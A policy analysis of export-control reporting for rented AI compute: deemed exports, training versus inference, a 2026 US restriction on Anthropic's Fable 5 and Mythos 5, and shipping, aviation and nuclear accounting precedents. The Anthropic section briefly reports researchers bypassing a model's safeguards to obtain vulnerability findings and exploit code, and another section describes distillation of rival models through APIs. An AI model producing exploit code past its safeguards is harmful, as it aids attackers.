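| Wassenaar guidance | National governments | Each government decides | Recommended records, regular checks and penalties |

### Does renting a chip transfer knowledge?

The subsidiary in the Malaysian example would receive login details but no plans for an H100. Its engineers could train a model for 90 days without learning how to design or manufacture the chip. The operator might release controlled technology if it also handed over confidential technical manuals, but an ordinary lease doesn't require that.

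The deemed-export rule applies to technology and source code, and an accelerator is neither. The rule would therefore not cover the lease even if the engineers worked in the same building as the chips. A Chinese engineer in Virginia can run a program on a restricted chip without anyone releasing technology. The model weights don't change this, because the tenant made them rather than receiving them from the operator.

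This seriously limits the analogy, but it doesn't make rentals less important. Bromley and Maletta reviewed past cases of weapons proliferation and found that technical data often had little effect without practical know-how, and that both often had less effect without controlled goods. A rental supplies the computing power that the controlled goods would have provided. A Chinese laboratory with skilled engineers and too few chips may gain more from 2,000 rented H100s than from a manual about them.

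A rental is also easier to measure and interrupt than a transfer of knowledge. One look at a drawing can be enough to transfer what it shows, and an engineer who has seen it can't be made to forget it. The deemed-export rule therefore has no minimum amount, and the license has to come before the disclosure. A government can exempt small rentals and still act on a notice that arrives after a large one has begun.

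The law on intangible technology transfer offers a precedent for basing export controls on who gains access, even when nothing moves. A drawing can become an export when a different person reads it, even if it never leaves the desk. Similarly, a different tenant can log in to accelerators that stay in the same racks. A change in the person's status can also matter. If an engineer takes a new citizenship, the EAR may require a license for the next release even though the job and the drawings are the same. The nearest equivalent in a rental is a Chinese company buying a Malaysian tenant in the middle of its lease.

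Lawmakers should apply that trigger to the tenant as a company, not to each of its employees. Otherwise, an operator would have to check the passport of everyone with a login, and a Norwegian university might have to report its own cluster because one doctoral student was Chinese. The trigger should also be the right to use the chips, rather than their actual use. A release happens only when somebody receives the information, but a duty to report a lease can start when the tenant reserves the chips.

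### Satellites and software keys are closer precedents

US law also has precedents for machines. Under the EAR, a person in the United States exports most kinds of civilian spacecraft by transferring registration, control or ownership to a national of a D:5 country or anyone located in one, even if the spacecraft is already in orbit. The ITAR apply a similar test when an American transfers an ITAR-controlled aircraft, ship or satellite to any foreign person.

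These provisions show that a transfer can count as an export even when nothing physical moves. They don't fully cover cloud rental, because the operator keeps control of the hardware and the customer gets only temporary use. A law on AI compute would have to cover the right to use a machine as well as ownership and control of it.

Software keys are even closer to a login. In December 2024, BIS specified that a key that lets a customer use software or hardware has the same classification as the product. If the product needs a license, so does the key, including a renewal key. After BIS adds a customer to the Entity List, a supplier may need a license to provide the next key even if the original sale did not need one.

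A renewed lease works in much the same way, since it gives the customer more time on a machine that has not moved. However, a software key normally unlocks a product the customer has, while a cloud login opens a session on somebody else's computer, and BIS treated the two differently. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, its view that remote use of hosted software was not an export applied only if users got no code, controlled technology or license key. For the November rule, BIS did not extend the provision on keys to cloud logins.

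### A deemed-export rule that already works by notice

The best existing model for a notice comes from quantum computing. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed new controls on quantum technology but gave employers a general license to share certain kinds of it with staff from D:1 and D:5 countries, two overlapping groups that both include China. The license excludes people on US blacklists. Employers don't have to apply case by case, but they must file annual reports, which BIS said would give the government "necessary visibility and oversight".

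The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports* requires the organization that released the technology to file a report for each calendar year by February 1 of the next. The report must identify the organization, describe the technology and any known end product, and give the same information about the employee as a license application would. When an employee with access leaves, the organization must report the departure within 30 days and state, if it knows, whether the person is going to work in a D:1 or D:5 country.

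A rule requiring notice of a tenancy change could copy much of this. One party has to file, the recipient's nationality triggers the filing, and work can go ahead without the government's approval. The report on departing employees shows that a duty to report can cover the end of access as well as the beginning.

Reports filed annually or after a lease ends would come too late for a government to do more than count short rentals. A 90-day lease that began on January 2 would end in early April, and an annual report might not reach the government until the following February, ten months later. A report due 30 days after the lease ended would arrive around day 120.

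### How well has the US enforced its deemed-export rules?

US auditors have criticized the oversight of deemed exports for more than 20 years:

- **2002:** The congressional watchdog GAO called for better controls on technology transfers to foreign nationals in GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).
- **2004:** The Commerce Department's inspector general warned that the rules might not stop sensitive transfers, in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004).
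- **2011:** GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) again found that the government needed to do more to prevent unauthorized releases.
- **2022:** GAO's *Export Controls* found that agencies had made only limited efforts to assess the risk of unauthorized deemed exports at universities.

In 2011, GAO recommended comparing the visas of skilled foreign workers with employers' export license applications, and the Commerce Department agreed. This was sensible because a visa record exists whether or not the employer applies for a license, so it can reveal a missing application. GAO also recommended that the department report to Congress on how it would carry out earlier recommendations on deemed exports, but the department did not comment on that recommendation.

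The most detailed recent audit is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). It examined 76 of the 17,801 license applications for exports to China that BIS had approved over five years and found that none of the approvals broke the rules. This is good evidence about how BIS handles applications, but it doesn't show how many companies failed to apply.

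The same auditors were much more critical of releases that needed no license. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has exempted deemed exports from its license requirements for advanced chip technology. Without a license, an American company can show a Chinese employee in California certain chip technology that it would need a license to send to China. BIS decided that the benefits of foreign talent outweighed the risk, and public comments mostly supported the decision. The exemption was still in the regulations in January 2026.

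Passing that technology on to China without permission remained illegal, and BIS relied partly on companies to prevent it through staff vetting, access limits and nondisclosure agreements. But BIS had no program to assess whether those measures worked. It agreed with the auditors' recommendation to do more and planned additional outreach to companies.

These audits show that the government didn't know how well the rules were working, but not that violations are common. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* pointed out that one GAO study of universities had not identified a single violation, despite its negative tone. That criticism is fair, but the lack of known violations is weak evidence of compliance because the agencies had not fully assessed the risk.

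Compute rentals should be easier to audit than intangible technology transfers. The Council of the European Union's *Export Controls on Transfers of Software and Technology by Intangible Means* (2005) notes that such transfers involve "no border controls and no carriers". A conversation may leave no record, but a large lease produces a contract, invoices and usage logs. An auditor can compare the chips an operator has billed for with the tenants it has reported, although this won't reveal a tenant hidden behind a reseller.

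BIS would have trouble doing this in Malaysia, because its rules commit its officials to follow a host country's laws as far as possible when they investigate abroad. A Malaysian regulator could inspect the operator directly if Malaysian law gave it that power. Any reporting duty should come with that power from the start, because BIS's experience with deemed exports shows that a government learns little when it leaves companies to check themselves.

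## Deciding whether training, fine-tuning, inference and API access count

A law that requires operators to report rentals of AI compute has to define which services count. Leasing 2,000 accelerators clearly should count, but asking a chatbot a question shouldn't, even though the chatbot also runs on somebody else's accelerators. The most workable test is whether a customer has a large block of chips set aside for it, because that is much easier to check than what the customer does with them.

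### What the customer gets from each service

A customer who rents bare chips, the infrastructure service (IaaS) in the Malaysian example, controls everything above the hardware and can keep the model weights. A rule limited to training would cover a training run on these chips, but the operator doesn't normally see the customer's code and might not know that a run was under way.

A managed training platform is a kind of platform as a service (PaaS). The customer uploads its data and training program and chooses how many chips to use. The provider starts the machines, spreads the job over them and restarts it after a fault. The customer gives up control of the servers but can usually download the weights, so it gets the same model it would get by renting the chips directly. The provider's software launches the job and may record that it is a training job, so a rule limited to training would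 be easiest to apply to these platforms.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. If the model belongs to the provider, the customer supplies the examples and chooses a few settings. The customer can normally use the adapted version only on the provider's machines if the model is closed, but may be able to download it if the model is open-weight. The provider's systems have to process the examples, so the provider can inspect them if its privacy terms allow. A rule on training would cover fine-tuning in principle, but most fine-tuning jobs are too small to reach a threshold meant for frontier models.

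Inference means running a trained model to get answers. In a dedicated inference cluster, one customer has a block of chips to itself. The customer may load its own model, or the provider may run one for that customer alone. The customer keeps the answers, and the weights if it brought the model. The provider can see how demand rises and falls, but often not what the customer is asking. A rule limited to training would not cover this service, even if the customer used 2,000 H100s for 90 days.

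An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that another company runs. The customer controls its requests and a few settings and keeps the answers, but it never receives the model's weights and usually shares the chips with many other customers. The provider can see every request and answer. For example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A rule limited to training would not cover API use.

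### Why a rule cannot leave out inference

Most existing thresholds apply only to training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging rules, and finds that none imposes obligations on inference. The EU law, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers can make up for less training with more inference, by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴. The 2,000 H100s in Malaysia could do that much training in about 15 days at 40% of their peak speed. The example shows how a model could stay far below a training threshold and still perform like one above it.

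Inference is also part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take more computing than adjusting the weights. A developer could use 500 H100s in Norway to adjust the weights and 1,500 in Malaysia to generate attempts. The Malaysian operator could honestly describe its cluster as running inference, and a rule that defined training narrowly would miss three-quarters of the chips that produced the model.

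Agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks, also run on inference. Ansari argues that their abilities can depend as much on the tools and memory around the model as on the model itself. A Chinese laboratory could use 2,000 rented H100s to run many agents that write code and test ideas for its next model, without training anything on those chips.

A tenant can also switch a cluster from inference to training overnight, and the operator may not notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check rules on both developing and deploying AI when the work uses thousands of chips for several months. Part of the task is confirming that nobody is using a known data center for undeclared work. That would be much harder if tenants could avoid declaring a cluster by calling it an inference cluster.

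The main argument for leaving inference out is that most of it is ordinary business, such as answering shoppers' questions, so including it would produce more notices, many of them about harmless work. But a government may be able to do more with notices about inference, since cutting off access hurts an inference customer more than one that has finished training.

### Distillation through an API

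A laboratory can use an API to copy some of a rival model's abilities. In distillation, it sends the rival model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have done this with its models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

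Distillation is a good reason to monitor APIs, but a notice based on computing power would be a poor way to find it, because collecting the answers takes so little computing. Suppose a laboratory collects answers totaling 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At roughly two operations per parameter, producing the answers takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. An H100 at full speed could do this in about 560 hours. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would need 5,600 chip-hours, or about 0.13% of the Malaysian lease.

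A threshold low enough to catch that job would also catch many ordinary businesses, and the laboratory could still split its requests among several accounts. The model's provider is more likely to notice, because it can look for suspicious patterns in the requests.

### How legal texts draw the line

The two versions of the pending Remote Access Security Act cover different layers of cloud service. The Senate version covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS), while the House version appears to extend to software as a service (SaaS), which would include most model APIs.

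The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) considers the Senate version too narrow because a company could train the same model on a managed platform. It proposes adding platform as a service (PaaS), including services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" a model. This would close the most obvious gap, and the word "operate" would cover many dedicated inference services. It is less clear whether a customer "operates" a model by calling it through an API.

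The Senate version is also too narrow to fully cover the dangerous uses it lists. According to IAPS, these include offensive cyber operations and surveillance campaigns. Both rely heavily on inference, and a customer might carry them out through the platform and software services that the bill leaves out.

IAPS warns that a very broad law could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software. But it doesn't think SaaS should be excluded for that reason, because Congress could specify which kinds of access to AI models BIS may control. For a reporting duty, the larger problem with covering all SaaS would be the number of customers, since the duty could extend to any shop with an AI help desk.

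The November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not distinguish between these layers. BIS wants to limit computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models. According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement depends on how much computing power a data center provides "to or for" the companies the rule covers. A large inference cluster therefore counts just as a training cluster does.

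The words "or for" could also cover a provider that runs a model on a Chinese company's behalf, and might even cover an API customer whose requests kept more than about 760 H100s busy. An operator whose chips serve thousands of customers at once would have trouble telling when one customer had passed that level.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on the purpose of the work. BIS considers these systems less threatening than the uses it wants to prevent, which include weapons development, cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and "weaponized disinformation". This reasoning is persuasive for online shops, whose product recommendations have little to do with weapons, but weaker for social media, where a system that chooses what millions of people watch could help to spread disinformation.

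### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department tried to control access by nationality to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for cyberdefense.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

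On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a license to export the models to any country or provide them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026).

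The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The company objected that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow flaw. It later tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

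The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of organizations to use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

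Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to powerful new models, faster information about misuse and computing power for testing. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including the restrictions on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access on July 1, 19 days after shutting it off.

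The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company that it needs a license. He cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person worldwide. The law firm also considered the letter inconsistent with BIS's opinions that remote use of software is not an export.

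A Harvard Law Review piece doubts that answering a prompt "releases" a model, because the user never sees its weights or source code. The department could reply that distillation lets users extract the model's abilities anyway. But the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. That comparison is convincing for ordinary users, but less so for a laboratory already collecting answers on a large scale.

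IAPS thinks it is unclear whether the letter covered remote access at all, while Mayer Brown reads it as covering API use. Anthropic acted on the broader reading, which was the safer choice for a company facing penalties. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later without settling the legal question. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

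A notice would be less disruptive than this license requirement, because a provider could keep serving customers while checking their identities. Reporting every API user would still be impractical. Ansari points out that customer checks for training usually involve large, identifiable customers, while API providers handle huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude much more on users' privacy.

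### A default for each service

A sensible default is to require a notice when a foreign customer gets a block of accelerators above a set size, whether it uses them for training or inference. On-demand use should count once it adds up to the same amount.

| Service | Case for counting it | Case against | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chips | The customer can train a model and keep it | The operator may not know what the work is | Count |
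| Managed training platform | The customer can get the same model as from bare chips | The boundary with ordinary software tools can be unclear | Count |
| Fine-tuning the provider's model | The customer can add abilities or weaken safeguards | Most jobs are small, and the weights often stay with the provider | Count only if the customer gets a large block of chips |
| Dedicated inference cluster | It can run agents, support reinforcement learning or switch to training | Most inference is ordinary business | Count |
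| Shared API | Customers can distill the model or use it heavily | No chips belong to one customer, and checking every user is impractical | Leave out, but report the model's provider if it is a foreign tenant |

The law should define these services by what the customer gets. Otherwise, an operator could put a simple web page in front of 2,000 H100s and call it software. An API service should count if the customer supplied the model or has a large block of chips reserved.

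Suppose a Singapore company runs ByteDance's model on the Malaysian chips and sells all the output to ByteDance. The notice should name ByteDance as a user. If the Singapore company instead runs an open-weight model for thousands of businesses, the notice should name only the Singapore company.

This default would miss most distillation and some very heavy users of shared APIs. Governments concerned about either could require model providers to report separately on their largest foreign accounts and any suspected distillation. Those reports should give usage in requests and tokens, because chip-hours are a poor measure of how much a customer has learned from a model.

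## Assigning rented compute to a state

The 2,000 H100s in the Malaysian example have ties to four other countries: Japan through their owner, Singapore through the reseller, China through the tenant's parent company and the United States through their designer. To count rented compute, these governments have to agree on which of them reports a lease and which country's total includes the chips.

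The state where the chips are is the best one to report them, because it can send an inspector. But its report should also name the other countries involved, since the chips stay in the same place when the tenant changes.

### Which states have a claim

International law gives states several grounds for applying their rules to a data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on two. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate conduct on its territory or conduct that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Several states can therefore have a valid claim to jurisdiction over the same chips.

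| State | In the Malaysian example | Basis of its claim | Weakness as the only basis for a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Malaysia | Territory | The entry stays the same when the tenant changes |
| The operator's home | Malaysia | Nationality of the operator | The entry stays the same when the tenant changes |
| The chip owner's home | Japan | Nationality of the owner | The owner may not know who the tenant is |
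| The chip designer's home | United States | Export controls on the chip | One country would get nearly all the world's AI chips |
| The tenant's home | China, or wherever the subsidiary is incorporated | Nationality of the tenant | This state cannot inspect the site and may not want to report |

A legal claim does not guarantee control. Japan can order the Japanese owner to hand over its contract, but it can't search a building in Malaysia without Malaysia's consent. Richardson and colleagues write that control depends on enforcement power, the cooperation of companies and existing international agreements.

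Governments have faced the same problem with data. According to *Sovereign 2.0* (2026), Canada warns that foreign laws may apply to cloud data wherever the servers are. France's SecNumCloud label for trusted cloud services is meant partly to protect sensitive data from other countries' laws.

### How often location and control diverge

Richardson and colleagues compiled a dataset of 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, drawing on news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked the entries by hand. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. Most projects had no published chip count, so the researchers used investment value as a rough measure of computing capacity.

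| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Same as the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than one in five projects, but these were larger and accounted for almost half of the investment value. Counting only by location would credit other countries with a lot of computing power that companies under US law can switch off.

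The researchers also estimated that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They took an estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States and added 48% of the remaining 46%. This figure is very approximate because the 54% comes from a survey of hyperscale data centers, the largest sites, while the 48% comes from investment in projects of all kinds, including some not yet built.

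The unknown operators add more uncertainty. If they were all American, the US share of foreign investment value would rise to 84% and the global figure to 93%. But the dataset also covers Chinese projects poorly, which would make the true figure lower. The reported 53% share of value with foreign operators seems to include Chinese companies' data centers inside China. Without those, it would be about 49%.

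The definition of an operator is also broad. It covers both companies that run a data center and companies that provide cloud services, and the list of default operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power. In some projects, the American company may control the building but have no access to customer accounts.

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separates three levels at which a country can control AI compute: the amount on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the accelerators. They studied nine cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, linked data centers. Of these, 132 had AI accelerators, and they were in 33 countries.

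A country can do well at one level and badly at another, and the authors conclude that the right level depends on what a government wants to achieve. At the supplier level, almost everyone depends on the United States. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had GPU data.

None of the three levels covers the tenant, so a new tenant would not change the answers. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has a similar focus. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes the act's four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location. Those tests suit a government choosing a safe supplier, but a government that wants to know who is renting chips also needs to know the user's country.

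### Ships and their flags

Ships, aircraft and nuclear fuel often have an owner in one country and a user in another, and states have spent decades working out who is responsible for them.

A ship sails under the flag of one state, which, with a few exceptions, has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas. In return, the flag state must exercise effective control over the ship in administrative, technical and social matters. In *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*, Heidar (2026), president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, explains how the Tribunal has interpreted these duties.

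Each state decides which ships it will register, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. In 1956, the UN's legal drafting commission proposed making this link a condition for other states to recognize a ship's nationality. Governments left that condition out of the treaty they adopted in 1958.

Two countries later made the argument anyway. Guinea said it did not have to recognize the flag of the *Saiga*, a ship registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Guinea-Bissau made a similar claim about the *Virginia G*, which was registered in Panama. The tribunal rejected both arguments, in 1999 and 2014. It held that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states can't disregard a registration because they think the link is missing.

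Critics say these rulings support flags of convenience, registries that accept foreign-controlled ships and are often accused of weak enforcement. They also say the rulings help the "shadow fleet", ships that evade sanctions or safety rules, find undemanding registries. Heidar replies that the tribunal decided only whether other states could ignore a flag, and left open what else might follow if a flag state fails to control its ships. But *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, from the UN shipping agency IMO, confirms that no binding international framework regulates the registration process.

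If AI chips had flags, as ships do, the Japanese company would register its 2,000 H100s with one government, which would then report every lease. The chips would appear only once in the world total. But an owner that could choose any registry might pick a government that never asked who was renting the chips, and other states would have to accept the owner's choice.

Governments can avoid this problem by assigning rented compute to the state where the chips are located. A ship needs a flag because no state governs the high seas, but a data center is always on some state's territory. An owner could move 2,000 chips to a more lenient country, but that is much harder than changing a ship's registration.

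#### When a leased ship changes flag

Shipping law also covers leases. Under a bareboat charter, a customer leases a ship without a crew and runs it as its own. The ship can then join a second state's register for the length of the lease. According to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *What is bareboat registration?*, the ship takes the second state's nationality and loses the right to fly its original flag. The second state gets jurisdiction over the ship, while the first keeps the record of who owns it.

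The law that applies to the ship is split in the same way. When a ship joins the Marshall Islands register under a bareboat charter, Marshall Islands law covers its operation, navigation and management, but the law of the original registry still governs the mortgage, according to International Registries' *Bareboat Charter Registration into the RMI Flag*. The UK Ship Register issues a certificate confirming that it has suspended a ship's British registration, so the ship does not fly two flags at once.

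In the Malaysian example, this system would keep the Japanese company on record as owner and move the chips to China's register for 90 days. China would then report the lease. The change of register would clearly record the change of tenancy, and nobody would count the chips twice.

However, the bareboat analogy fails because a bareboat customer takes over the ship, while a cloud tenant gets only a login. A time charter is a closer match. The owner keeps its crew on board, the customer pays to decide where the ship goes, and the flag does not change. Malaysia also has no reason to give up its authority over machines on its own soil, and China could not inspect them there. States could still copy the temporary registry entry for the user without transferring jurisdiction.

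### Aircraft and Article 83 bis

The state where a plane is registered normally has to oversee its safety. This is difficult when an airline in another country leases the plane and flies it from there. Article 83 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, lets the two states agree to transfer some of these duties to the airline's state.

The duties the two governments can transfer concern compliance with the rules of the air, radio licenses, certificates of airworthiness and crew licenses. After the transfer, the state of registry is no longer responsible for them. But under ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1980), the transfer has no effect for other states until either the two governments have registered the agreement with ICAO, the UN aviation agency, and ICAO has made it public, or one of the two governments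 has informed those states directly.

Transfers under Article 83 *bis* are optional, so the article does not create a general duty to report leases. It does give the state of registry a strong reason to report, because other states can still hold that state responsible until they receive notice.

The paperwork is fairly light. An agreement names the two states, the operator, the aircraft, the duties and the duration (Vaugeois 2026, *Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical Agreements*). One state enters these details in ICAO's online system and the other approves them. The plane carries a certified summary, so an inspector in a third country can see which government is responsible. By February 2026, the public register held more than 5,500 entries, including other kinds of aviation agreements.

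How this would apply to the Malaysian lease depends on which company corresponds to the airline. An airline both runs the plane and uses it, but a cloud lease divides those roles between the operator and the tenant:

- **If the operator is like the airline,** the duty to report moves from Japan, the owner's state, to Malaysia. This is sensible because Malaysia can inspect the site. But a new tenant would not trigger a new agreement, because the operator would be the same.
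- **If the tenant is like the airline,** the duty moves to China. That would record the change of user, but it would leave the reporting to a government that can't inspect the chips and may prefer to keep the lease quiet.

Treating the operator as the airline is safer, as long as Malaysia must also report each new large tenant. Malaysia could then delegate some of the work by agreement, for example by having Singapore check the reseller's customer. Malaysia would remain responsible to its partners for the whole report until it told them about the arrangement.

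A separate agreement for every lease would be too slow for customers that can book chips half an hour ahead, so Malaysia and Singapore would need one standing agreement that covered all their leases. A global treaty could also take a long time. In October 1980, governments signed the protocol that added Article 83 *bis*, but it needed 98 ratifications and did not enter into force until June 1997. Vaugeois counts 182 parties to the protocol today.

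### Nuclear material and its obligations

The nuclear industry's approach is the closest to what a register of rented compute would need, because it can link several countries to the same material. When Australia sells uranium, it requires the buyer's government to accept conditions, such as peaceful use only and no transfer to a third country without Australia's consent. Uranium under such conditions is "obligated" to Australia. Obligation accounting tracks which states hold these rights, wherever the material is and whoever owns it.

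This is difficult because uranium passes through many countries and plants mix it along the way. A Japanese power company might buy Australian uranium, have it converted in Canada and enriched in France, and then have it made into fuel in Japan. Nobody can pick out the Australian atoms at the end. DFAT's *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, from Australia's foreign ministry, describes two principles that solve the problem:

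- **Equivalence.** When obligated uranium loses its separate identity, the plant designates an equal quantity of the same material as obligated. It can't substitute a lower grade, such as natural uranium for enriched.
- **Proportionality.** If 30% of the uranium going into a process is Australian-obligated, 30% of what comes out is too.

The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares this to a bank account, where depositors expect to get their money back but not the same notes and coins.

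One batch of uranium can carry several obligations. Australian uranium enriched in the United States becomes obligated to both countries, and its users have to meet both sets of conditions. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has single codes for combinations such as Australia and EURATOM, the European nuclear community. In one example from GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016), uranium picks up obligations to Australia, Canada, EURATOM and Japan before it reaches an American reactor.

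#### Swaps that move no material

Companies can also exchange obligations while the uranium stays where it is. GAO counted 817 such swaps in the United States between October 2003 and November 2015. Companies mostly used them to supply customers who wanted uranium with particular obligations, or none, and to avoid the cost and danger of transporting it.

In an example from Hembree and Beacom's *Process for Obligation Exchanges/Swapping*, one plant gives up the obligations on 500 kilograms of Australian-obligated uranium and 75 kilograms of Canadian-obligated uranium, and another plant takes them on. The second plant must have enough unobligated uranium of the same type. Both plants file a report, and the national database checks that the reports match. US authorities must approve any swap that involves a foreign plant, and they generally do so if they would have allowed a physical shipment.

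That last test is a good precedent for cloud rentals because a change in the records counts as much under it as a shipment does. BIS used similar reasoning in its rule on remote access.

The record-keeping can still fail. GAO found that 17 plants had at some point swapped away more obligated material than they had. Most of these shortfalls were brief, but one lasted 18 months and persisted through three rounds of checks.

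#### What would carry over to chips

Under a similar system, Malaysia would report the lease, and its entry for the 2,000 H100s would list Malaysia, Japan, Singapore, the United States and China, along with each country's role.

The principle of equivalence would suit a cloud provider well. A provider that moved jobs among 10,000 identical H100s would record that the subsidiary had the use of 2,000 of them, without needing to list their serial numbers. It could not substitute older, slower chips in the record. A regulator could catch some errors by checking that the leases did not add up to more than 10,000 chips.

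Proportionality works for shared chips but not for shared models. If a Chinese and a Malaysian company split a cluster equally, the records can assign half of it to each. But if they train one model together, each can keep a full copy of the weights. In nuclear accounting, Australia's conditions also cover the plutonium that a reactor makes from Australian uranium. Extending a chip's labels to the weights trained on it would be much harder, because anyone who has the weights can copy them, so there is no fixed quantity to account for.

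Unused hours on a chip cannot be stored as uranium can. A count of tenants on December 31 would miss a 90-day lease that began in February. A register of compute therefore needs the dates of each lease as well as a balance.

The labels would also differ in meaning from nuclear labels, which identify a government that has rights over the material. China would not have rights over the chips in Malaysia just because a Chinese company rented them. Other governments would use the Chinese label to see who was using the chips. Japan and the United States would not get a veto either, unless Malaysia agreed to one or they already had that power under their own laws.

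The nuclear system is at least evidence that such a register can be affordable. As of 2016, the US database handled about a million transaction records a year from roughly 420 organizations and cost $4 million a year to run, excluding the organizations' own costs. Countries could also build the system without waiting for a global treaty. Australia built its part through separate agreements and now has 25, covering 43 countries, according to DFAT's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement*.

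### One country or several

The main advantage of assigning each chip to a single country is that the totals add up. It also makes clear which government is responsible for a missing report. But any single choice leaves out something important. Counting the 2,000 H100s only as Malaysian leaves out a Chinese company's lease, while counting them only as Chinese suggests that China controls chips that a Malaysian operator could switch off at any time.

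Recording several countries avoids this but creates a risk of double counting. Suppose that, besides the Malaysian lease, a British company owns 500 H100s in Norway and rents them to a Japanese company. The register would show:

| Country | Chips on its territory | Chips its companies own | Chips its companies rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 2,000 | 500 |
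| United Kingdom | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| **Total** | **2,500** | **2,500** | **2,500** |

Each column is correct, but adding all three would give 7,500 chips, three times the real number. The same mistake is possible with estimates of jurisdiction. If the United States has a claim to 76% of the world's computing capacity and other countries have 46% on their territory, both figures can be right even though they add up to 122%, because some capacity is counted in both.

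Governments can prevent most double counting with two rules. They should all use the same reference number for each block of rented chips, and nobody should add together totals for location, ownership and use. The second rule is easy to break in a speech or a headline, so every published figure should have a label showing which of the three it measures.

It is still useful for several governments to collect reports on the same lease. Japan could ask the owner and Singapore the reseller, and both could compare the answers with Malaysia's entry. A shared reference number would help governments recognize that the reseller's report and the operator's describe one lease of 2,000 chips rather than two, and a mismatch would then show that somebody had made a mistake or left something out.

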